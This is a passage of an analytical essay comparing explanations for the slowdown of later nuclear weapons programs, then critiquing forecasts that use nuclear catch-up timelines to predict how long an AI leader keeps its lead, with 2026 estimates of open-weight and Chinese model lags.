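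This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares successes with failures rather than early programs with late ones. All six abandoned programs in Hymans's chart began in 1970 or later, while seven of the ten successes began before then, when incomes in most countries were lower. A country with $5,520 per head in the 1970s could have been further behind the leading economies at the time than a country with $3,773 in the 1950s. A fairer test would measure each country's income relative to the richest countries when its program started.

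Income per head is also a poor measure of engineering ability in Libya and Iraq, which earned much of their income from oil, and of the total resources available to a poor but enormous country like China. The figures do undermine the simplest version of the argument, that later states couldn't afford a bomb, but those states may still have lacked the factories and engineers to use the money well.

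A lack of industry also doesn't explain some of the failures well, because South Korea and Brazil both had growing industries. South Korea's program ended largely because of what other governments did.

### Treaties, supplier controls and attacks

After India's explosion in 1974, governments made it much harder to buy the plants that produce fissile material. Gheorghe considers this the main reason so few states have acquired nuclear weapons since. In her account, suppliers competing for sales offer better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions, and buyers can play them off against each other. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 10! / (4! × 6!) = 210 different groups of four to play off in this way. The great powers can stop this only by persuading suppliers to follow common rules, which is hard when those powers are bitter rivals.

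India exploited this competition in the 1950s. It negotiated with Britain, France, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union, making sure each heard about the others' interest. Canada sold India a reactor, the United States provided heavy water for it, and American technology helped India build a reprocessing plant. By 1964 India was producing plutonium.

The United States and the Soviet Union responded to India's explosion by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. From January 1976 its members were supposed to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. South Korea was then trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. Washington persuaded France to withdraw its offer, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. American analysts had thought South Korea could get a bomb within ten years, but this was no longer possible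 without the foreign plants. President Chun Doo-hwan ended the effort by 1981. South Korea is the best evidence that obstruction slowed later programs, because France withdrew its offer of a specific plant at a known time and the program did not recover.

Hymans replies that the treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not detect Iraq's huge program until after the 1991 war. He also rejects the idea that American threats of preventive war after the Cold War caused the slowdown, because it had started earlier.

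His own dates support him on this point. They can be used to split the record of the programs begun since 1970 at the end of 1990:

up to 1990: 2 successes in 99 program-years = 2.0 per 100

after 1990: 1 success in 60 program-years = 1.7 per 100

The early programs had produced 13.2 successes per 100 program-years. Almost all of the decline therefore came before inspections became stricter.

But this does not rebut Gheorghe's explanation, because she dates effective controls from 1975. By Hymans's dates, all seven early programs had finished by 1974, and every later program was either running when the suppliers organized or began afterward. This timing fits her explanation very well, but it fits the explanation that weaker states had begun to seek the bomb equally well, so dates alone cannot show which is right.

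Hymans and Gheorghe also consider different kinds of trade. Gheorghe counts sales of whole plants but not components. An agreement among suppliers could stop France from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant while Iraq went on buying parts unnoticed.

Gheorghe tests her theory on the number of nuclear states, not on how long programs took. That number could stop growing because fewer states tried, even if each attempt took as long as before. She also concludes that no state that began seeking nuclear weapons, or the option to build them, in the late Cold War got the bomb, but this depends on when North Korea's effort began. North Korea is a counterexample if it began in 1980, as Hymans dates it, but not if it began with the exploration that Singh and Way date to 1965.

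According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues more broadly that governments rely too heavily on restricting sales of nuclear technology and wrongly believe that all but a few advanced countries must buy it abroad. If he is right, controls can explain only part of the delay. Controls can also backfire, as when Argentina began its secret enrichment program in response to American laws of 1977 and 1978 that cut off supplies of enriched uranium, according to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014).

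Sanctions are hard to evaluate because they may work best on states that never start a program. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that most of their success has gone unnoticed for this reason. If the threat of sanctions deters the states with the most to lose, the ones that try anyway will be unusually isolated or determined. Sanctions would then be one reason why weaker states made so many of the later attempts.

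Military attacks can end a program. Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's secret reactor on September 6, 2007, probably a few weeks before Syria would have loaded the fuel. But Hymans says Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq prompted the secret weapons project there. In 2013 he predicted that bombing Iran would rally scientists who had been reluctant to give their government a bomb. The June 2025 strikes on Iran may eventually show whether he was right.

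### Slow by choice

Narang argues that states seeking the bomb rarely *sprint*, his term for going as fast as they can, although most scholars assume they do. A sprinter works openly and needs to be safe from attack and economic pressure. In *sheltered pursuit*, a major power tolerates the program and protects it from others. A vulnerable state without a protector resorts to *hiding*, often giving up speed and efficiency for secrecy.

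The five great powers could sprint, which a review published by NDU Press (2024) describes as going "as fast as a state's economic and scientific legs can carry it". Few states since have been able to, so later programs might have been slower even with equally good engineers. A poor state could sprint and still be slow, so Narang's strategies don't replace the other explanations.

The table applies Narang's categories to the successful programs in Hymans's chart. India, which Narang treats as a hedger, is left out.

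| Strategy | Years to a bomb | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9 | 5.6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel 15, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | 20.7 |
| Hiding | South Africa 5 | 5 |

The sprinters were fast, as expected, but secrecy does not explain why other successful programs were slow. The only successful hider took five years, while the three slowest successful programs all belonged to states with a protector. Narang says such sheltered states should hurry, because the protection may not last. Perhaps these states went slowly to avoid embarrassing their protectors, or because they were weaker than the great powers. Narang's categories seem to better explain which programs survived than how long they took.

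Hymans rejects the idea that later programs took longer because their leaders lacked the will to build a bomb. His list includes only dedicated programs, and wavering leaders did not stop early programs from succeeding. After France's decision of December 1954, several prime ministers tried to set it aside, yet France tested a bomb in February 1960. This is a good reply to the idea, but it doesn't address leaders who badly wanted a bomb and thought that moving fast would get them caught.

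Koch found that foreign threats affect whether a state starts a program but matter much less than domestic institutions for whether it accelerates. The link between independent nuclear agencies and acceleration resembles Hymans's argument, but the mechanism may differ. Independent scientists may do better work, or they may be better at persuading leaders to spend more.

Pakistan deliberately slowed its nuclear program in 1989. Its civilian and military leaders agreed that they already had enough capability to deter an attack, and they may also have wanted to reassure Washington.

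Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, observes that for five decades states with the technology to make fissile material have tended to delay or give up the weapon. Argentina may be an example of a state in little hurry. In 1973 it chose a Canadian power reactor over a German offer that included the latest centrifuge technology, which Monteiro and Debs take as evidence that it wasn't seeking a bomb. Such cases lengthen the average program only if a dataset counts them as programs, and Hymans leaves Argentina out.

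### South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea and Libya

The table summarizes how well each explanation fits four of the later programs.

| | South Africa: bomb in 5 years | Pakistan: bomb in 18 years | North Korea: bomb in 29 years | Libya: gave up after 33 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad management | fits if its engineers had independence | fits if its leaders interfered | fits | fits |
| Weaker states | fits fairly well | fits | fits | fits |
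| Obstruction | does not fit | fits until about 1979 | fits in part | fits until 1997 |
| Strategy | does not fit | fits in part | does not fit | hard to tell |

South Africa is the most useful case because it was fast for a later program, even by Jo and Gartzke's longer count of eight years. It finished three years after the suppliers' guidelines took effect, and it hid its work, so obstruction and secrecy should both have slowed it down. It was also the most industrialized country in Africa, so its speed fits the view that weaker states were slower. Robert Kelley, a former international inspector, compared the South African and Iraqi programs in an article subtitled "The Importance of Management". But good management and a stronger industrial base could each explain the difference between the two programs.

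In the 1970s, the United States tried to block Pakistan's purchases. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, according to Shaw, the United States put opposing Moscow ahead of stopping Pakistan's program. If obstruction had been the main cause of delay, Pakistan should have moved faster from about 1980. It first enriched uranium to low levels in 1978 and reached high enrichment in 1983. Those dates fit a boost from American tolerance, but they also fit engineers gradually learning to run centrifuges.

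For North Korea, Hymans points to the Kim family's authoritarian management, though he admits that outsiders cannot know exactly what happens inside the country. The state was also poor. Narang thinks the program would probably have failed without Chinese protection, which may explain why it succeeded but not why it took so long. Diplomacy caused part of the delay, and would have delayed a well-managed program too. Shaw notes that the 1994 agreement with the United States, while it lasted, kept North Korea from using the Yongbyon reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

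Libya could not buy a complete centrifuge plant until 1997, 27 years after its program began. A shortage of willing suppliers may explain much of that time, but not the next six years, when Libya had the equipment and left much of it in crates. Owning the equipment is evidently a poor guide to whether a state can use it, yet Gheorghe lists Libya among the countries outside the suppliers' agreement that were capable of selling enrichment technology.

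### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

India and Pakistan are a better comparison than most, because both were poor and Hymans rates India's institutions as fairly strong. His chart's figures of ten years for India and 18 for Pakistan seem to support him, but they have different endpoints, a nuclear explosion for India and an operational weapon for Pakistan. Pakistan had a testable device after 11 years, so the two countries may have taken almost the same time to produce a design that worked. Pakistan did this under tighter supplier controls, though it also had a Chinese bomb design. On these dates, the comparison offers little evidence that either management or obstruction was a major cause of delay.

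Koch's dates for decisions to accelerate allow a more direct test of Hymans's claim about urgency. Researchers could rate each state's institutions in the year its leader ordered an acceleration, then measure the time to the next technical milestone. If Hymans is right, acceleration should shorten that time in states with strong institutions and barely change it, or even lengthen it, in states with weak ones. Iraq after 1987 fits his prediction. Pakistan, which ordered accelerations in 1975 and 1977 and was enriching uranium by 1978, fits only if its scientists were well protected from political interference. Two cases cannot settle the question, and the ratings would have to come from people who did not know how the programs ended.

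Purchasing records could help show whether a delay came from obstruction or from problems inside the country. Historians could use them to check whether engineers were waiting for equipment or already had it and could not make it work. South Korea never received its reprocessing plant, so its delay was caused by obstruction. Libya's delay after 1997 came from its own lack of skill, organization or interest. Iraq would be the most informative program to study this way because it could buy a great deal, depended on unreliable suppliers and changed managers halfway through.

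## Using nuclear timelines to predict how fast AI rivals catch up

A few forecasters have tried to estimate how long the leading company or country in artificial intelligence could keep its lead by looking at the dates of countries' first nuclear tests. Historians agree on most of those dates, so this approach avoids disputes over when programs began. But it ignores most of what the program datasets record about slow and failed efforts.

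### The works that use nuclear dates

In an early example, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) asked whether one government could reach an "intelligence explosion" months or years before its rivals. In such an explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and design their own successors, greatly speeding up progress. Shulman and Armstrong listed the first tests of the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and noted that the Soviet Union had used spies and Britain had taken part in the American project. They inferred that gaps this long would let an AI leader secure a monopoly if progress sped up enough.

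The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a wider sample in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It covers six technologies that both superpowers considered important during the Cold War, and gives the approximate time between the first country to develop each one and the second:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
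| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, and compares them with the time AI might take to go from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began, but if it takes decades, several projects would probably go through it together. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the speed of AI progress, which forecasters cannot learn from Cold War dates. The fission bomb has the second-longest gap of the six technologies, so a forecaster who looks only at the bomb would predict a much longer lead than the median gap of 20 months.

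Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, takes dates for fission bombs, fusion bombs and intercontinental missiles from Bostrom's table, but his main figure is an estimate of how long key ideas took to leak from the American and British projects, roughly two months to two years. He infers that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The leading project would then have almost no time for safety work at the end, so he argues that its developers should do that work alongside the rest of development.

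A country that obtains a leaked idea still has to build the weapon. By Ord's dates, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets very detailed information about the plutonium bomb in October 1945, and they tested their own almost four years later. Some ideas also took longer than two years to leak. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb, and the Soviets learned this from spies in March 1943. Ord's conclusion also depends on AI rivals being able to act on a leaked idea much faster than Soviet engineers did.

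*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 Asia Society strategy paper, uses the date of the first Soviet nuclear test to argue that AI leads do not last. It notes that "America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years" and predicts that competitors will copy advanced AI too. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of that length could be decisive. Knowing when the Soviets tested a bomb can't resolve their disagreement with the Asia Society about how much an AI leader could do in four years.

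Other strategy papers draw different lessons from nuclear history or get their estimates elsewhere. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry rather than how quickly the Soviets caught up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 RAND report, examines industrial leads such as Britain's in machinery and considers whether an AI lead could grow instead of eroding. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), compares the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with that from nuclear weapons. But its statement that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), depends on a rapid intelligence explosion.

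Nuclear timelines are also a small part of the academic literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects such as arms control, international agencies, deterrence and safety rules. Of the works on the bomb's early development, Hatz credits only Ord's with a conclusion about how closely rivals would follow.

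### The case for the comparison

Ord makes a good case for studying the bomb. Its developers knew from the start how important it would be, and many AI developers believe the same about their own work. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, which makes the war something of a natural experiment. Historians have documented these efforts in detail, so we can see how rivals worked on the same problem in secret more clearly than we can for most other technologies.

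The history also suggests why a follower can be quicker than a leader. Before Hiroshima, governments could not be sure that a bomb was possible at a price they could afford. Afterward, the Soviet Union knew it was possible and immediately expanded its program. Followers can also avoid dead ends. Soviet physicists believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium until spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. They then found a suitable design almost at once. Rivals likewise learn from a new AI model that its abilities are achievable. This comparison does not depend on the exact dates of the nuclear tests.

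A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviets needed less than four, which is evidence against the claim that secrecy and a head start guarantee a long lead. The Asia Society's remark works well as a counterexample of this kind, but it is not a basis for forecasting how fast AI rivals will catch up.

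Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that AI has many civilian uses, that its development is hard to detect and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and ambitious policy ideas, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. But the number of years a country took to build a bomb is a good forecast of how long an AI rival will take to catch up only if the rivals, their starting points, the obstacles and the goal are similar enough.

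### Errors that change the number

Forecasters can easily confuse a rival's catch-up lag with its time-to-bomb, because both were four years for the Soviet Union by Singh and Way's dates. The two can differ widely, as in India, where the lag was 29 years and the program took ten. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which he says took 3.5 years. An AI leader's head start could still be shorter than that, because a rival that started six months after the leader and worked at the same speed would finish six months after it.

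A forecaster has even more freedom in choosing the start date. Ord counts 6.5 years from the discovery of fission to the American bomb, but only three from the government's major commitment. The program spent more than 100 times as much in those three years as in the three before. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear program from 1939, gave it a much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists. Its bomb took ten years from 1939, six from 1943 or four from 1945, so a forecaster can make rivals look slow or fast by choosing an earlier or later start date.

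For AI, the clock could start when a company is founded, when it trains its first large model or when it decides to match a particular competitor. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, suggest that researchers may reach a point where they understand the problem well enough for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to greatly shorten the remaining work. Counting from that point would give a time closer to the American three years than to the 6.5, but forecasters would first have to recognize that researchers had reached it.

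Leaving out failed programs makes followers look faster. Of the 16 non-American programs in Hymans's chart, nine succeeded, with a median length of nine years. Including the other seven with the Kaplan–Meier method raises the estimated median to 15 years. A list of the best AI models has a similar bias because it omits companies that tried to compete and gave up. For a leader worried about even one rival catching up, the fastest follower still matters more than the typical one.

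Later nuclear programs took longer, but weaker states made many of these attempts, and suppliers tried harder to stop them. The slowdown therefore may not mean that followers generally fall further behind as a technology matures. A forecaster of AI competition would also have to know who is trying to catch up and how much others are obstructing them.

The effect of obstruction is hard to measure in AI as well. According to the Asia Society, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States was tightening its controls on chip exports. Anthropic, an American AI company, blamed the small gap in 2026 on evasion of those controls and on "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. It argued that action against both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The shrinking gap could mean that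 the controls don't work, or that they would work if governments enforced them.

Kroenig's hazard ratio of 4.4 for sensitive foreign help could also mislead. Suppose it is applied to an AI company that obtains the leader's secrets and would otherwise catch up in seven months. The typical wait falls to 1.6 months if the company's chance of success is the same every month, but only to 4.3 months if that chance rises with the square of the time elapsed. Across the ratio's full confidence interval, the wait ranges from 12 days to 6.7 months. Even that range assumes that an estimate based on nine acquisitions by states applies to companies.

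A state's decision not to build a bomb can also look like inability. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about lessons for AI, argues that the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project were mistaken about the race with Germany, because the Nazis decided against a comparable effort. Technical error also played a part in Germany's failure to produce a bomb, since Ord describes how a wrong measurement led its scientists to reject graphite for their reactors. But that failure does not show how long a determined German program would have taken. Similarly, an AI company may score poorly on the hardest tests because it has spent its money on developing cheap models. If it changed its priorities, it might catch up sooner than its past results suggest.

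### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

A country builds its first nuclear weapon only once, so the Soviet lag behind the United States will always be 49 months, whatever either country built later. AI has no agreed threshold of this kind, and the Asia Society likewise says that AI development has no clear finish line. The US nuclear monopoly is an awkward comparison because it ended at a clear point, when the Soviet Union built its first weapon.

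Some nuclear thresholds are less clear. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and Ord notes that the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The Soviet Union was one or three years behind the American test of 1952, depending on which Soviet test counts. Bostrom's table gives the 1953 date but lists a gap of 36 months, which fits only the 1955 test.

After 1945, many Americans predicted a Soviet bomb in five years without saying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947. In September 1948, the CIA thought the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. AI forecasters have to consider several rivals and often disagree about what they are predicting, whereas forecasters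 of the Soviet bomb had only one rival to consider and a weapon that their own country had already built.

When the frontier moves, a follower can trail by the same number of months forever. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If leader and follower each improve at a steady rate, then

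time to draw level = gap in points / (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

Suppose the follower is eight points behind the leader. If it gains 18 points a year and the leader gains 14, it catches up in 8 / (18 − 14) = 2 years. If both gain 14, it reaches each score about seven months after the leader did but never catches up, so a seven-month lag doesn't mean the follower will catch up in seven months.

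The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to become vastly superior to people. A rival that starts six months behind reaches the nine-month point three months after the leader has become vastly superior. If AI instead improved at a steady 14 points a year, the same six-month lead would equal seven points.

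### How far followers trailed in 2026

Most estimates of the lag compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through a company's service. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap only partly, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch index and found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The four-month and seven-month averages differ partly because they cover different models and years.

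The lag can also depend on the skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. A September test of visual reasoning, which used photos of IKEA furniture being assembled, put open-weight models about seven months behind. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

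Developers can tune their models to public tests, so private tests may give a different estimate of the lag. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of a US government evaluation from May 2026, one commenter pointed out that American models had done best on tests that only the US government could run.

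Researchers also have to decide how to convert scores into months of lag. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a researcher can match the follower with the model just below or just above it, or fit smooth lines to the data. The choice affects the estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model from April 20, 2026. In data from Epoch AI, it scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The lags below are calculated from the scores and release dates.

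| Method | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|
| Match with GPT-5, released in August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Match with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Straight line between those two models | 6.8 months |
| Points behind the best closed model on April 20, at 14 points a year | 5.3 months |
| The same calculation on April 23, after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.6 months |

In the last two rows, the lag grows by more than a month in three days, although Kimi K2.6 did not change. The scores are also uncertain: Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is more than nine months of progress at the recent rate. The models' scores probably share some of this error because they come from many of the same tests, so the gap between two models may be less uncertain than either score.

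A gap in scores can look very different from a gap in time. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the difference between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index to compare each open model with the earliest closed model that had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. It was also 15 percent behind the best closed model, which had 60 points.

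Release dates don't show when a company first had a working model. If the leader holds its model back for three months and its rival releases its own as soon as it works, the lag between release dates is three months too short.

### One claim, many values of N

Suppose someone argues that "followers needed four years to match the American bomb, so an AI leader has four years". The four years are correct for the Soviet Union's first test, but other choices are also defensible:

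| What N measures | N |
|---|---|
| First Soviet test after the first American test | 4 years |
| The same lag without Soviet spying | 5 to 6 years |
| Soviet program, counted from 1943 | 6 years |
| Soviet program, counted from 1939 | 10 years |
| Soviet fusion bomb after the American one | 1 or 3 years |
| Median gap for Bostrom's six technologies | 20 months |
| Median length of the nine successful follower programs | 9 years |
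| Median length of all 16 follower programs, allowing for unfinished ones | 15 years |
| Median catch-up lag of the nine successful followers | 24 or 28 years |

According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, and the second row adds that time. In the last row, the median is 24 years with Singh and Way's dates and 28 with Hymans's. Both are much longer than the median program because most of the followers started their programs long after 1945.

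Which of these numbers to use depends on the question. The Soviet lag is the relevant figure for a leader worried about its strongest rival, but it is a single case. Someone who wants more cases can use Bostrom's six technologies, which cut N to less than half, though it is debatable whether a rocket is a better guide to AI than a bomb. The program lengths are relevant to a rival that has not started yet. The median catch-up lag describes when a typical follower arrived, and a leader's first competitor may arrive 20 years before that.

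For companies that already compete in AI, the lags measured in 2026 are better evidence than anything in the table because they come from those same companies. N is months in those measurements. The nuclear record is more useful for situations they don't cover, such as a leader that stops releasing its models and tries to keep its methods secret. Even then, it has only one close precedent and a few looser ones.

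### What an honest comparison would report

An honest forecaster would state which events start and end the period being measured, and give the range that other reasonable dates produce. They would also report how many follower countries the estimate is based on and what happened to those that failed, and explain why the AI rivals should resemble those countries in resources, determination and the opposition they face. For existing AI developers, the forecaster would first give their measured lags, along with the tests and matching method used.

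The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies that may have saved it one to two years. In five other Cold War technologies, the second country followed the first by one month to five years. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight or Chinese models about three to ten months behind the leaders, depending on the models, the tests and the method. If AI progress accelerates or leading companies stop releasing their best models, neither the Cold War gaps nor the 2026 lags will reliably predict how many months ahead the leader is.
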